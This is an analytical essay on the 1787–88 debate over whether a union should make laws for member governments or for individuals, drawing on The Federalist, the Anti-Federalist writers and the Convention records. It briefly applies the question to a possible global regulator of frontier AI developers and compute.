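# Laws for Governments or Laws for Individuals: The Federalist Argument and a Global AI Regulator

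## Background: leagues, federations and whom their laws bind

A union of states can make rules for its member governments, which must then act on them, or for the people and firms inside those states. Americans debated this choice in 1787 and 1788 while deciding whether to replace the Articles of Confederation with the present Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison argued that a union whose laws bind only governments can enforce them only by war, and that a lasting union must therefore govern individuals directly. Their opponents, the Anti-Federalists, feared that a central body with that power would end up governing everything. International bodies face the same choice, including proposed global regulators of artificial intelligence (AI), which could give orders to governments or directly to companies.

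### What Congress could do under the Articles

The thirteen states were at war with Britain when the Continental Congress adopted the Articles in November 1777. According to the National Archives' *Articles of Confederation*, they were in force from 1 March 1781, when Maryland became the last state to ratify, until the Constitution took effect in 1789. The third article accurately describes the union as "a firm league of friendship". A league, or confederation, is a union whose common body makes rules for its member governments, which in turn govern the citizens. Each state had one vote in Congress whatever its size, and nine states had to agree to decisions on war, treaties, borrowing and the number of troops.

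The Articles of Confederation, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, gave Congress wide powers. It decided on war and peace, exchanged ambassadors, made treaties, ran the post between states, fixed the value of coin and appointed the senior officers of the army. But it depended on the state legislatures for money and soldiers, and could only send each state a requisition, a demand for a quota. The quota of money was based on the value of the land and buildings in each state, and the taxes to pay it were to be "laid and levied by the authority and direction of the Legislatures". The quota of soldiers was based on the number of white inhabitants. Each legislature appointed the regimental officers and raised, clothed and armed the soldiers at the expense of the United States.

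The Articles of Confederation legally bound the states to comply with Congress. Article IX made requisitions for troops "binding", and Article XIII obliged every state to abide by Congress's decisions on the matters entrusted to it. But the Articles set no penalty for a state that failed to comply. Hamilton, writing as Publius, the pen name he shared with Madison and John Jay, described the resolutions of Congress in *The Federalist 15* as laws in theory and "mere recommendations" in practice. In *The Federalist 21*, he noted that Congress could not fine a state or suspend its privileges, and that no clause allowed it to use force. He argued that a right to use force could not be inferred from the nature of a union either, because Article II left the states every power that they had not "expressly delegated".

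Even where the Articles provided for judges, they gave no one the job of carrying out the judgment. Disputes between states, such as those over boundaries, went to a special court. If the two sides could not agree on its members, Congress named three people from each state, the parties took turns striking names until thirteen remained, and seven to nine of those were drawn by lot. The court could proceed if one side stayed away, and its sentence was final. The last step in the procedure was to send the sentence to Congress, to be filed among its acts.

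Congress did act on individuals in a few fields. In *Federalist No. 40*, Madison listed captures at sea, piracy, the post office, coins, weights and measures, trade with Indian nations, rival land grants, and courts-martial, which could impose death without a jury or a civil magistrate. He had a motive for making the list long, because critics accused the Constitution's framers of overturning the principles of the Articles, and examples of authority over individuals in the old system made the new one look less novel. Some of his examples are weak, since a standard of weights hardly affects anybody until an officer enforces it, but postage and courts-martial are solid. Hamilton also conceded that "legislation for states", his phrase for rules addressed to governments as collective bodies, did not apply to every power Congress had. It applied to raising money and men, and he thought the rest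 depended on those.

### From the war debt to the ratification debate

The war left Congress with large debts, and it had no tax of its own beyond postage. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Annapolis Convention*, the first attempt to give it one was an amendment sent to the states in February 1781 for a duty on foreign goods, meant mainly to encourage foreign lenders. An amendment needed the approval of every state legislature. Rhode Island refused, and Virginia withdrew its consent (Financial History, 2017).

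Congress meanwhile kept asking the states for money. Its estimate for the service of 1783, in the collection Documenting the American South, came to 6,000,000 dollars, including 2,609,320 for army pay. The covering letter expressed hope that the states would give the matter "early attention". In January 1783 Madison moved that Congress declare permanent funds, operating throughout the United States, indispensable for doing justice to its creditors. Teaching American History's *Notes on Debates, 28 January 1783* shows that the delegates set aside the words "to be collected under the authority of Congress", leaving the harder question of who should collect the money to be dealt with separately.

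In a compromise of April 1783, Congress again asked for import duties, this time for a limited term, and also asked the states for 1,500,000 dollars of other revenue. The text in *Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) in Wisconsin, gives each state's share, from 256,487 dollars for Virginia down to 16,030 for Georgia. These shares were provisional because, two years after the Articles took effect, nobody had yet applied their rule for dividing the burden. This plan also failed. CSAC's *The Confederation Period* records that no proposal to let Congress tax or regulate commerce ever won over all thirteen legislatures. Madison later complained that a majority in one state, with one sixtieth of the American people, had stopped a measure that the other twelve states, with fifty-nine sixtieths, had wanted.

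Reformers then gave up on single amendments. In September 1786 twelve delegates from five states met at Annapolis, Maryland, to discuss trade. They unanimously adopted a resolution, introduced by Hamilton, for a convention to amend the Articles, according to Teaching American History's *Annapolis Convention Resolution*. Congress agreed in February 1787 and set the meeting for Philadelphia in May, for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles. In *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, a memorandum from that April, Madison put the states' failure to meet requisitions first among the system's defects. Without sanctions, he thought, the union was really a treaty among independent states, and its laws were "in fact recommendatory only".

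By the middle of June the delegates at Philadelphia had stopped trying to revise the Articles of Confederation and were designing a new government. They also decided that conventions elected by the people, rather than the state legislatures, would vote on the Constitution, and that approval by nine states would put it into effect, so that one state could no longer block the others. Madison admitted that these changes departed from the convention's instructions.

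The contest over ratification was hardest in New York and Virginia. Hamilton, Madison and Jay wrote eighty-five essays supporting the Constitution, signed "Publius", which together became *The Federalist*. The Constitution's opponents, the Anti-Federalists, were writers and politicians with no single programme. Many of them granted that the Articles had serious faults. They objected that the Constitution would consolidate the states into one nation.

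### Scope and addressee

That charge treated two properties of a government as one, and Madison separated them in *Federalist 39*. The first is the "operation" of its powers, or their addressee, meaning whether they bind states as political bodies or citizens as individuals. The second is the "extent" of its powers, or their scope, meaning how many subjects they cover. Madison judged the Constitution mostly national in operation, because its ordinary laws would reach citizens directly, though a lawsuit between two states would still treat them as states. He judged it federal in extent, because its authority reached "certain enumerated objects only" and left everything else to the states. Lawyers call the powers on such a list enumerated powers.

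The two properties vary independently, which gives four kinds of body.

| | Rules bind governments | Rules bind persons or firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Few subjects** | A postal treaty, under which each country's post office delivers the others' letters | A city transit authority that fines passengers without a ticket |
| **Most subjects** | A ministry that instructs town councils on schools, roads, housing and refuse, and never deals with a resident | An ordinary national government, which taxes, licenses and punishes its citizens |

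Hamilton did not object in principle to the postal treaty. He saw nothing absurd in a league of independent nations for purposes stated precisely in a treaty, so long as everyone understood that it rested on good faith. The Articles used the same arrangement for much more. They gave Congress responsibility for war, diplomacy and the common defence, a good part of what a national government does, but required it to work through thirteen legislatures.

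The disagreement over the Constitution falls in the right-hand column. A ticket inspector has direct authority over passengers, meaning that he can bind them without another government first passing a law to that effect, but he has no say over their wages or marriages. Authority over persons is therefore not enough to make a general government, one whose powers extend to most subjects of public life. Madison placed the Constitution in the upper box, though with a much longer list of subjects than any transit authority has. The Anti-Federalists expected it to end up in the lower box. They disagreed about what happens to a list of powers once somebody holds them, which definitions cannot settle.

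### Binding, judging and executing

After deciding whom a rule binds, somebody must judge whether that person or state has broken it, and somebody must carry out the resulting order by seizing goods, closing premises, making an arrest or collecting a sum. This last step is called execution. In a city with its own traffic court and bailiffs, one authority does all three. In a union, the tasks can be divided, so that a common body binds individuals and judges them but relies on its members to execute its orders.

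Congress depended on state courts to enforce its rulings on captured ships. During the war it encouraged privateers, private vessels with permission to capture enemy ships. A privateer's owners kept the proceeds if a court approved the capture. State courts held the trials and Congress heard appeals. When Congress reversed a Pennsylvania judgment over the sloop *Active*, the Pennsylvania courts refused to comply, and according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Court of Appeals in Cases of Capture, 1780-1789*, Congress let the refusal stand for fear of a crisis. In 1780 it set up a proper court of appeal with three judges. A draft of the law would have required state courts to carry out the new court's rulings, but Congress removed the requirement, then rejected a milder resolution asking the states to pass such laws themselves.

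The Federal Judicial Center's *Penhallow v. Doane's Administrators* follows one case through this system. In October 1777 a New Hampshire privateer captured the *Lusanna*, a ship carrying whale oil, as a British vessel. Her owners, from Massachusetts, said the crew had only posed as loyalists to get safe passage. A New Hampshire jury found for the captors, and the state's courts refused to allow an appeal to Congress. The owners appealed anyway, and in September 1783 the new court ruled that the ship and cargo should be returned to them. But New Hampshire tried to have Congress overturn the ruling, and the owners' attempts to collect through state courts failed.

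After 1789 the owners' side took the old judgment to the new federal courts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1795 but reduced the award from $38,518.69. The captors ignored the order to pay and then a warning that they would go to prison. They appear to have paid only when a federal judge ordered warrants for their arrest, more than eleven years after the first ruling against them.

The captors were private persons, and a court of the union had ruled against them in 1783, so the union already had direct authority over individuals and a common judge. It lacked an officer who would enforce the ruling without asking New Hampshire. One lawsuit is weak evidence, and the federal courts of the 1790s also had the backing of a ratified Constitution, which must have made defiance look less promising. But military discipline supports the same conclusion. Congress made the rules, courts-martial tried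 the soldier and the army carried out the sentence, all without needing any state legislature to cooperate.

AI raises the question again because the industry is concentrated. Few firms are frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the most capable level of their time. They all need large amounts of compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which AI models train and run, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. A global body could therefore plausibly write rules for the developers themselves and track who holds the chips, which would be impractical for an activity spread across millions of small businesses. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and an international inspector who wanted to shut down a data centre in either country would need that country's government to let them in.

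## The Federalist argument: laws for governments can be enforced only by war

Most of Hamilton's opponents agreed with him that Congress was too weak. In 1781 Madison had proposed the obvious remedy, which was to let Congress keep giving orders to the states and punish those that disobeyed. By 1787 he and Hamilton both thought this could not work, because the only way to punish a government is to use an army against it.

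### The argument in steps

Hamilton, as Publius, gave the argument its fullest statement in *The Federalist 15*, which a New York newspaper printed on 1 December 1787. He called legislation for states the "great and radical vice" of the Confederation. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A rule is a law only if it carries a sanction, meaning a penalty for disobedience. Without one it is advice.
2. A penalty can work in only two ways: through courts and their officers, which Hamilton called the coercion of the magistracy, or through military force, the coercion of arms.
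3. Courts and officers can act only on persons. A court can pronounce judgment against a state, but if the state holds out, only an army can make it comply.
4. A union whose rules bind only its member governments must therefore meet each breach with war or let it pass.

Hamilton put the conclusion more strongly, writing that in such a union every breach "must involve a state of war". This is not literally true, since the states under the Confederation ignored requisitions for years and nobody marched on them. The defensible version is that such a union can respond to a breach only by going to war or by doing nothing. The rest of his case concerns what happens to a union that repeatedly does nothing.

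The first step, that a rule without a penalty is only "advice," is true by definition. People follow many rules that carry no penalty, so the definition does not show that states will ignore such rules. To show that, Hamilton needed a separate account of how governments behave, and he gave one.

Even if courts can reach only persons, a court could enforce a law against a state without war, because a state acts through people. If a treasurer held back money the state owed the union, the court could order him to pay and jail him if he refused. But the union would then have authority over an individual, which is what Hamilton wanted.

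The weak step is the claim that penalties come in only two kinds. Eleven days later, when Publius listed in *The Federalist 21* the penalties that Congress lacked, he included fines and the suspension of privileges. Somebody has to collect a fine, which brings back the choice between the treasurer and the army. But a union can suspend a privilege without sending anyone into a member's territory, for example by no longer counting its vote or by refusing its ships entry to the other members' ports. Hamilton did not explain in either essay why such a penalty would fail. He might have answered that the Congress of the 1780s had few benefits to withhold, and that closing the other states' ports to Massachusetts would have hurt those states' merchants too. But that answer concerns one poor and loosely joined union and does not follow from the nature of governments.

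### Why states default

Hamilton argued that members of an assembly feel the disgrace of breaking their word less than a person acting alone, because they share it. Faction makes this worse, and groups do things for which their members "would blush in a private capacity". He added that people who hold power resent outside control, so he expected each member of a union of smaller sovereign bodies to pull away from the centre. James Wilson, a Pennsylvania delegate, made the point more sharply at the Philadelphia convention. He said that a private citizen does not care whether the state or the union exercises a power, as long as it is used for his good, but a state legislator has an interest in keeping it for the body he sits in.

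If a measure of the union needs thirteen legislatures to carry it out, each will judge whether the measure suits its own state at that moment, even if it has no right to. It will do so without knowing the circumstances that led the common council to act. Hamilton concluded that any important measure could be fully carried out only if all thirteen states agreed. If each state independently complied nine times out of ten, all thirteen would comply only about one time in four. This calculation slightly overstates the difficulty, because Congress could get by on partial payment and often did.

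It also treats the states' decisions as independent, whereas Hamilton thought each state's decision depended on what the others did. Unequal compliance came first, he wrote, and then the states that had paid began to ask why they should carry more than their share. One after another, they withdrew. Madison had described a similar problem in his memorandum of April 1787, but he wrote that distrust of one another's compliance might stop every state from complying, "although it should be the latent disposition of all". If each state would gladly pay when sure of the other twelve but would hate to pay alone, universal payment and universal default can both last, and which one occurs depends on what the states expect of one another. Game theorists now call this an assurance problem. Hamilton's states, by contrast, look for an excuse to pay less, and would still prefer to pay less if everybody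 else paid in full.

States that merely distrust each other may need only good information about who has paid, while states that want a free ride need a penalty. Roger Sherman of Connecticut gave some support to the distrust explanation at the Convention on 20 June 1787. According to Teaching American History's *Wednesday, June 20*, he said that the legislatures had been afraid of taxing people too hard, that nobody had been able to apply a proper rule for the quotas, and that because the accounts were unsettled, "every State supposed itself in advance". If he was right, better accounts would have solved part of the problem. Sherman was defending the state legislatures, but he also granted that Congress lacked the powers it needed.

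Madison's other two reasons do not depend on distrust. Every general measure burdens some members more than others, and local politicians seeking popularity will exaggerate the unfairness where it exists and suspect it where it does not. He thought acts of Congress were like state laws that were only recommendations to citizens, or that each county could review before deciding whether to obey. Nobody would expect such laws to take effect.

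### The exception for precise treaties

In *Federalist 15*, Hamilton made an exception for leagues that rest on a treaty, but only if the treaty fixes the details of time, place, circumstance and quantity and leaves nothing to future discretion.

The requisition system did not meet those conditions. Congress had what Hamilton called an "indefinite discretion" over how much money and how many men to demand, limited only by the rule for dividing the burden. Each requisition was therefore a new decision by Congress, which invited every state to make its own. A treaty that obliges a country to supply six warships each June leaves its legislature much less to argue about, and any shortfall is easy to see. Hamilton did not give this reason for the exception, but it fits his complaint that legislatures always reopen the question of whether a measure is proper.

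Hamilton did not expect such treaties to be dependable. He wrote that they were subject to "observance and non observance" as interests and passions dictated, and recalled the triple and quadruple alliances of the early eighteenth century, which the powers of Europe broke almost as soon as they had made them. If the American states wanted that relationship, he wrote, the plan would be consistent and practicable, but it would make them friends and enemies by turns. His exception therefore means that a league with fixed terms makes sense as an arrangement, even though its members may not keep their word.

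Hamilton's argument therefore applies to what he called "discretionary superintendence", a common council that keeps issuing new orders as circumstances change. This includes any body that has to respond to events, but may not include a treaty containing a single fixed prohibition.

### The violent end and the slow one

In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton described two ways a confederacy of this kind can end. The violent one begins when the union tries to use force against a state that has defaulted on its obligations. Without a large standing army, the union has to rely on its loyal members, so enforcement becomes a war between two groups of states, which the stronger group wins whether or not it has the law on its side. The defaulting state will seldom be alone, because others that have also defaulted will join it to protect themselves, and a large state will win over its neighbours by warning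 that liberty is in danger. If it finds no allies at home, foreign powers will be glad to help. Hamilton expected the first such war to end the union.

Hamilton thought that the Confederacy was already close to its "more natural" death, in which states stop paying and no war follows. States that have paid do not want to fight those that have not, and find it easier to stop paying too. He wrote that "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all", because no state would be left to accuse the others.

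*The Federalist 20*, by Madison and Hamilton, uses the Dutch republic to describe another way a weak union can end. The Dutch union required its seven provinces to agree unanimously on important matters, but in emergencies its assembly ignored the rule. It accepted the peace of 1648, which recognised Dutch independence, without Zealand's consent. The paper argues that a weak constitution ends either in dissolution or in officials seizing the powers that public safety requires, and that once they have started nobody can be sure where they will stop. On this argument, people who wanted a weak centre because they feared central power had reason to fear a weak centre too. The reasoning is sound enough, whether or not the Dutch history is accurate, because officials who must act and lack the legal means will be tempted to act illegally.

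According to the same paper, the Dutch had more than once collected unpaid quotas "at the point of bayonet". That was possible because one province, Holland, was stronger than all the others, and several of the others were too small to resist. Madison and Hamilton thought it impossible in a union with several strong members of roughly equal power. So their claim is narrower than the phrase "only by war" suggests. Where one member dominates, force against the others may work without a general war, though it serves that member at least as much as the union.

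Before deciding to use force against a state that has not paid, the other states also have to know whether it was unwilling or unable to pay. Hamilton wrote that this would often be impossible to tell, that every state that defaulted would claim it could not pay, and that a majority in the national council could exploit the uncertainty to excuse its friends and punish its rivals. *Federalist 21* explains that the uncertainty could not be resolved because neither the value of land nor the number of inhabitants measures what a state can afford. Hamilton asked New Yorkers to compare Kings County, on Long Island, with Montgomery County upstate. The two counties differed in active wealth far more than their land values or populations would suggest. He concluded that quotas would always be unfair, and that if Congress found a way to enforce them, the unfairness would be enough to break up the union.

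This last difficulty applies mainly to demands for money and men, because a state can hardly plead that it was too poor to refrain from something. In the 19 June debate in Teaching American History's *CC Day 22*, Madison gave the Convention examples of states breaching duties to refrain. Virginia and Maryland had made a compact with each other without the consent that the Articles required, as had Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Massachusetts had raised troops in peacetime and was adding to them without telling Congress. These breaches were easy to recognise, but they went unpunished. Uncertainty about a state's ability to pay made default easier to excuse, but even without that uncertainty Congress would have had no penalty to impose.

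Madison's speech also mentioned a response other than war or inaction. After the special court for disputes between states ruled against Connecticut's claim to land in Pennsylvania, Congress granted Connecticut public land. Madison could see no motive for the grant except to bribe the state into accepting the ruling. He presented this as a scandal, but it kept the peace, and Hamilton's choice between courts and arms omits it. Its defect is that other states will see that a state was rewarded for threatening to disobey.

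### How the Convention gave up force against states

Madison had earlier held the opposite view. The states had failed to deliver the food that Congress requisitioned in February 1780, and according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Coercive Powers Amendment* (2015), Congress could then either bypass the states with taxes of its own or force them to comply. It explored both options in early 1781. In February it asked the states for the import duty that Rhode Island later refused, and in March it turned to coercion.

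CSAC's *Amendment to Give Congress Coercive Power over the States and Their Citizens* (2024) documents a proposal to let Congress enforce its decisions by force. On 6 March 1781, five days after the Articles took effect, Congress appointed James Varnum, James Duane and Madison to plan how it could carry out its acts inside the states. Their report of 16 March, mostly in Madison's handwriting, proposed an amendment. Its text argues that because every state had a duty to abide by the decisions of Congress, Congress already had a "general and implied power" to enforce them. The amendment would have made that power explicit, allowing Congress to use force by sea and land against a defaulting state, seize goods belonging to the state or its citizens, and cut off its trade. In May Congress referred the report to a larger committee, which proposed a much milder version in July. Neither version became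 part of the Articles.

The plan's ban on trade would have penalized a state without an invasion, a kind of penalty that the two categories in Hamilton's later argument omit. The seizure of citizens' goods would have reached individuals, but the wrong ones. A merchant could have lost his ship because his legislature had not voted a tax.

In April 1787 Madison still listed the lack of coercion among the main vices of the system. He wrote that coercion is essential to government but did not settle who should be subject to it. The Convention began at the end of May with the Virginia Plan, a set of resolutions Madison had helped prepare. One clause would have let the union use force against a state that failed in its duty.

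George Mason, a fellow Virginian, argued against the idea behind this clause before the delegates reached it. According to Teaching American History's *Wednesday, May 30*, he said that punishment could not, in the nature of things, fall on states collectively, and that the union needed a government that could act directly on individuals and would punish "those only whose guilt required it". Mason's objection concerned justice, whereas Hamilton's main objection was that force would fail. Mason's objection would still apply if an army could easily subdue a state such as Delaware, but Hamilton's would not.

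The clause came up the next day, and nobody opposed Madison's motion to postpone it. According to Teaching American History's *Thursday, May 31*, he said that the more he thought about using force against people collectively, the more he doubted that it was practical, just or effective. Force against a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment, and the state would probably treat it as ending every agreement that bound it. He said a union with such a clause "seemed to provide for its own destruction".

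A week later, Madison proposed replacing force with a national veto over state laws. In the speech in Teaching American History's *Friday, June 8*, he argued that the whole nation could not enforce a decree against Massachusetts if some of its neighbours helped it, and he called a government that relied on such force "visionary and fallacious". Critics found the veto clumsy. John Lansing of New York predicted that the states would send up as many acts as there were days in the year, and doubted that a member from Georgia could judge a law for New Hampshire. The Convention dropped the veto in July. A veto also could not have made a state legislature pass a tax. The union's main trouble was that the states failed to act, so it needed the power to raise money itself.

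The idea of using force against states returned on 15 June, when William Paterson of New Jersey presented a plan for the delegates who wanted to keep the Confederation. The New Jersey Plan left Congress with one vote for each state and gave it some new powers. It authorised the federal executive to call out the forces of the states against any state, or any body of men within one, that blocked an act of Congress or a treaty. Madison observed that many of the plan's provisions would also act directly on individuals, as the old rules on piracy and captured ships already did.

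Madison warned the small states, the plan's main supporters, that they would be its only victims. The large states would be "impregnable", he said, and the power of coercion would be a cobweb that caught the weak and amused the strong. The warning was shrewd, because he wanted the small states' votes. It also undermines any claim that using force against states makes them equal under the law. Later that day seven states voted to go on with the Virginia Plan, three voted against, and Maryland was divided.

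Mason returned to the subject on 20 June. Paterson had admitted that his plan could not work without military coercion. Mason asked whether the militia of one state would march into another to collect overdue taxes, or whether the invaded people would instead rise together and leave the union. He said that civil liberty and military execution were as incompatible as fire and water, and that a bayonet could not distinguish the innocent from the guilty. He accepted military force against citizens only in a rebellion. Mason later refused to sign the Constitution and campaigned against it, so even opponents of the plan could agree on this point.

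Luther Martin of Maryland replied that the Virginia Plan would need just as much coercion, because a national government that ran short of revenue would have to fall back on quotas. He was right that quotas would bring back the need for coercion. The finished Constitution met his objection by letting Congress tax people directly, for as much as it needed. Martin also complained that federal courts inside the states would be ineffectual and arouse jealousy, and the wording of the Constitution could not settle that objection in advance.

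Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut took up the argument in the ratification debate. At the Convention he had rejected Madison's view that one breach of the Articles could dissolve the whole agreement. In January 1788 he told Connecticut's ratifying convention that everybody accepted the need for some coercion, and that the only choice was between a coercion of law and a coercion of arms. He argued that the law singles out the guilty individual, while an army sent against a state harms the innocent along with the guilty. His version combines Hamilton's two kinds of penalty with Mason's point about justice, and it is easier to defend than Hamilton's because it does not require every breach to end in war.

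The Constitution contains no clause for using force against a state. It lets Congress call out the militia "to execute the Laws of the Union", suppress insurrections and repel invasions. So the framers still allowed military enforcement, but against people who resist the law instead of against governments.

### Doing nothing and open resistance

Hamilton raised an objection to this argument himself in *Federalist 16*. If a state dislikes a federal law, it can obstruct the officers who enforce it against its citizens, and the union will again have to choose between force and surrender. His reply, the most original part of the argument, rests on the difference between "non compliance" and "direct and active resistance".

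When a federal measure needs a state legislature to pass a law, the legislature can defeat it by not acting, or by passing a law that only appears to comply. Citizens may not notice, and the state's leaders can even take credit for sparing them a burden. A state can't defeat a federal law that applies directly to citizens by doing nothing. A federal tax collector, for example, can collect the tax whether or not the legislature has met, and to stop him the state would have to violate the Constitution openly.

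Madison used a recent example from New Jersey against Paterson's plan. The state's legislature had voted to refuse a requisition from Congress. After deputies came to object, it withdrew the vote but passed no act to comply. The legislature was willing to give up an embarrassing open refusal because it could avoid complying just as well by doing nothing.

This part of the reply is strong because it rests only on the assumption that people find it easier to leave something undone than to defy a law in public, not that states are wicked or individuals obedient. Hamilton expected open defiance to be rare under direct laws, not impossible, whereas default was routine under the Articles. He granted that a state might resist openly if the union behaved tyrannically, and that some conflicts spread through a whole nation and end in "revolutions and dismemberments of empire", which no form of government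 can always prevent.

How rarely states would resist openly depends on conditions that Hamilton named. Open resistance would succeed only if the legislature, the judges and most of the people supported it. Honest judges would hold the state's action void, and people loyal to the Constitution would side with the union. It was plausible to expect such judges and such loyalty in a country whose people had just fought a war together and were voting on the Constitution through their own conventions. It would be much less plausible where people regarded the common government as foreign. There the legislature, the courts and the public might all oppose an outside officer, and the state's leaders would gain popularity by turning him away. Hamilton's contrast would still hold, but open resistance would carry little political risk.

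Direct authority over individuals also requires someone to make the arrest or collect the money. In the *Lusanna* case, the captors went years without paying because New Hampshire withheld its help, so the state could still obstruct the union by doing nothing. Direct authority prevents this only if the union has its own officers or can rely on the state's.

Madison argued on 30 May that under the Articles, a large state had influence outside Congress as well as inside it, because a measure largely failed if a state like Virginia ignored it. Virginia therefore lost little when Delaware had an equal vote. Once the union's laws took effect without the state legislatures' involvement, a small state's vote would count for as much as a large one's, and the large states would want votes in proportion to their populations. Giving a common body direct authority removes its strongest members' informal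 veto, so they can be expected to ask for something in return.

### State officers as the union's officers

Opponents of the Constitution charged that the new government would need an army to carry out its laws. In *The Federalist 27*, published on Christmas Day 1787, Hamilton answered that it would mostly use existing state officers. Federal laws on the subjects listed in the Constitution would be the supreme law of the land, and every state legislator, judge and executive officer would swear an oath to observe them. The states' legislatures, courts and magistrates would thereby become "auxiliary to the enforcement of" federal laws. Citizens would deal with the same sheriff and judge whichever government had made a law, and would stop distinguishing between state and federal laws.

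Relying on state officers seems to bring back the weakness that Hamilton had just removed, since an officer can neglect a federal law as easily as a state legislature could neglect a requisition. Hamilton relied on the officers' oath, and on prudent government giving them no reason to refuse. The better defence is that the union could act without them. A requisition was a claim only on a state legislature, so if the legislature failed to act, Congress had no one else to turn to. A federal tax is a debt that the citizen owes, and if the state's officers will not collect it, the union can send its own. The states' help is then a convenience, provided that the union has enough officers and money to do without it. Otherwise, the union would in practice depend on the states to execute its laws, much as Congress had.

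Hamilton had two further reasons for expecting little violence. First, a faction that thinks it can defeat one state's government is less likely to resist when that government can call on the resources of the whole union. Second, people become attached to a government they deal with in everyday life, while one that stays "at a distance and out of sight" can hardly engage their feelings. He inferred that the union would have less need of force "in proportion to the familiarity and comprehensiveness of its agency", and that extending its authority to matters of internal concern would strengthen it.

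Hamilton predicted that a union which touched more of daily life would need fewer soldiers, because familiarity would make people loyal to it. He gave no evidence for this beyond the general maxim that man is a creature of habit. The prediction also fits poorly with the promise of a government confined to a short list of subjects. If familiarity is what makes force unnecessary, a common body that regulates one narrow field will be unfamiliar to nearly everybody, and will have to depend on its members' officers or on compulsion. Anti-Federalists such as the writer who called himself Brutus also expected the union to touch more of daily life, but thought the states would disappear as a result.

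## The Anti-Federalist argument: authority over individuals grows into a general government

The most capable opponents of the Constitution accepted much of Hamilton's case. In *Brutus 7*, Brutus admitted that nobody could rely on a power to demand money without a means of collecting it. In *Federal Farmer 17*, Federal Farmer agreed that using force on a state that had not paid could start a war. Both men wrote under pen names, and scholars still dispute who Brutus was. *Essays of Brutus I through XVI* lists Robert Yates, Melancton Smith and John Williams as candidates.

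The Anti-Federalists rejected Hamilton's remedy of giving the central government authority over individuals. They thought that a central body with its own taxes, courts and officers would go beyond the subjects listed in the Constitution, and that the states would lose their revenue and then their reason to exist.

### A union that can do without the states

A week after Madison's *Federalist 39*, the Federal Farmer made nearly the same distinction between how much power a union has and its "mode of exercising" that power. He argued that the mode affects what becomes of the states.

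He argued that requisitions make the states indispensable because only state officers can collect the money. Under direct taxation, thousands of collectors would owe their jobs to the union instead. In *Federal Farmer 18*, he wrote that the state legislatures would then need to meet only to choose senators and presidential electors, and that the federal government could otherwise "go on for ages" without them.

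Hamilton had praised the same feature, but the Federal Farmer feared it because a state that cannot obstruct the centre has lost its main check on it. Both were right that the states would lose this power. But a state could lose it and keep its functions, just as a town council can go on running the schools for decades while a tax office ignores it. The Anti-Federalists therefore also had to show that the centre would take over what the states did.

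Madison's replies stressed how far the new government would still depend on the states. In *Federalist 39* he pointed out that the states would vote on ratification separately and have equal votes in the Senate, so the plan was partly federal and partly national. In *Federalist 45* he added that Congress would probably let the states raise their own shares of any internal tax, and that otherwise state officers would generally collect it for the union. Any separate federal collectors would be far fewer than the state officers. These last points were forecasts of how Congress would choose to act, and the Federal Farmer's complaint was that nothing in the Constitution required Congress to act that way.

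### From shared taxes to empty treasuries

*Brutus 1* called taxation the most important power a people can grant, because in time it would "draw all other after it". The Constitution barred the states from issuing paper money, and from taxing imports or exports without the consent of Congress. That left them with internal taxes, such as those on land, houses and goods, which Congress could also impose in any amount and by any method.

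Brutus, in *Brutus 6*, asked what would happen when the people could not or would not pay both governments. If a farm could spare ten dollars a year, and Congress demanded seven and the state six, the farm would be three dollars short. Brutus argued that Congress would have to suspend the state's tax in order to collect its own. It could claim that power under the clause allowing it to make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers, and the clause making federal law supreme would oblige state judges to accept this. The states could then raise money only with the permission of Congress, and Brutus had written in *Brutus 5* that a government that cannot pay its own doorkeeper does not really exist.

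The argument is valid if federal taxes are heavy enough to use up what people can pay, but Brutus gave no evidence that they would be. He also became more certain of his case. In October he gave the example of Congress repealing a state tax but denied suggesting that the Constitution would authorise it. By the end of December he thought suspending state taxes would "certainly" be necessary.

His account of how a tax turns into regulation holds up better. An excise is a tax on goods made or sold inside the country. If Congress laid one on cider, which farmers make everywhere, it would have to find out how much each of them made. It could give one man in each county the sole right to keep a cider mill, license every mill and demand security from the owners, or send officers to measure the output. To tax beer, it would have to license breweries. Congress would end up making rules for orchards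 even though it wanted only revenue. Brutus noted that Britain already had such taxes and that its excise on cider had caused riots.

In *The Federalist 17*, Hamilton answered the charge that a government acting on individuals would absorb the states' powers. He saw nothing that would tempt its officials to do so, because he thought ambitious men cared about commerce, finance, diplomacy and war, and found only "slender allurements" in the ordinary business of a state. He also believed that states could encroach on the union more easily than the union could encroach on them, because people are more attached to what is near.

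Hamilton's reply addresses the fear that national politicians would covet local business for its own sake, but Brutus's mechanism does not require that motive. Hamilton's own list of attractions includes finance, and in Brutus's account the pursuit of revenue extends to local businesses such as the cider mill. Brutus also expected Congress to see the states' remaining powers as "a clog upon the wheels" and to remove them for convenience. In *Federalist 27*, Hamilton later weakened his own reply, because if the union wins loyalty by dealing with internal concerns, a national government has a reason to take an interest in them.

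Some critics argued less carefully. *An Old Whig VI* predicted that the centre would take over any productive tax a state invented. Patrick Henry, the most famous orator among the opponents, told Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788 that the people would face "two sets of tax-gatherers". He said Virginia's own sheriffs had robbed people under the eyes of the legislature, so he expected worse from federal sheriffs whose masters sat in Philadelphia or New York. Henry's concern was who could discipline an official, and it would apply even if the federal government never took a dollar from the states. He also objected to the Constitution's opening words, "We, the People", because he thought a confederation had to be an agreement among states, and an agreement of the whole people created one consolidated government.

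### Judges who decide how far their own government reaches

A list of powers limits a government only if somebody enforces the limits. Under the Constitution, federal courts would make the final decision on what the list meant, and Brutus thought they would read it broadly (*Brutus 11*). Their authority covered cases "in law and equity" arising under the Constitution. In English law, equity meant deciding by the purpose of a rule where its words fell short. The preamble listed the Constitution's purposes as justice, domestic peace, the common defence and the general welfare, and Brutus thought these covered everything governments do.

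He also thought judges would gain from interpreting the Constitution broadly, since each extension of federal law would bring them more business, more dignity and probably higher pay. Congress could not overrule them on the Constitution's meaning and could remove them only for crimes.

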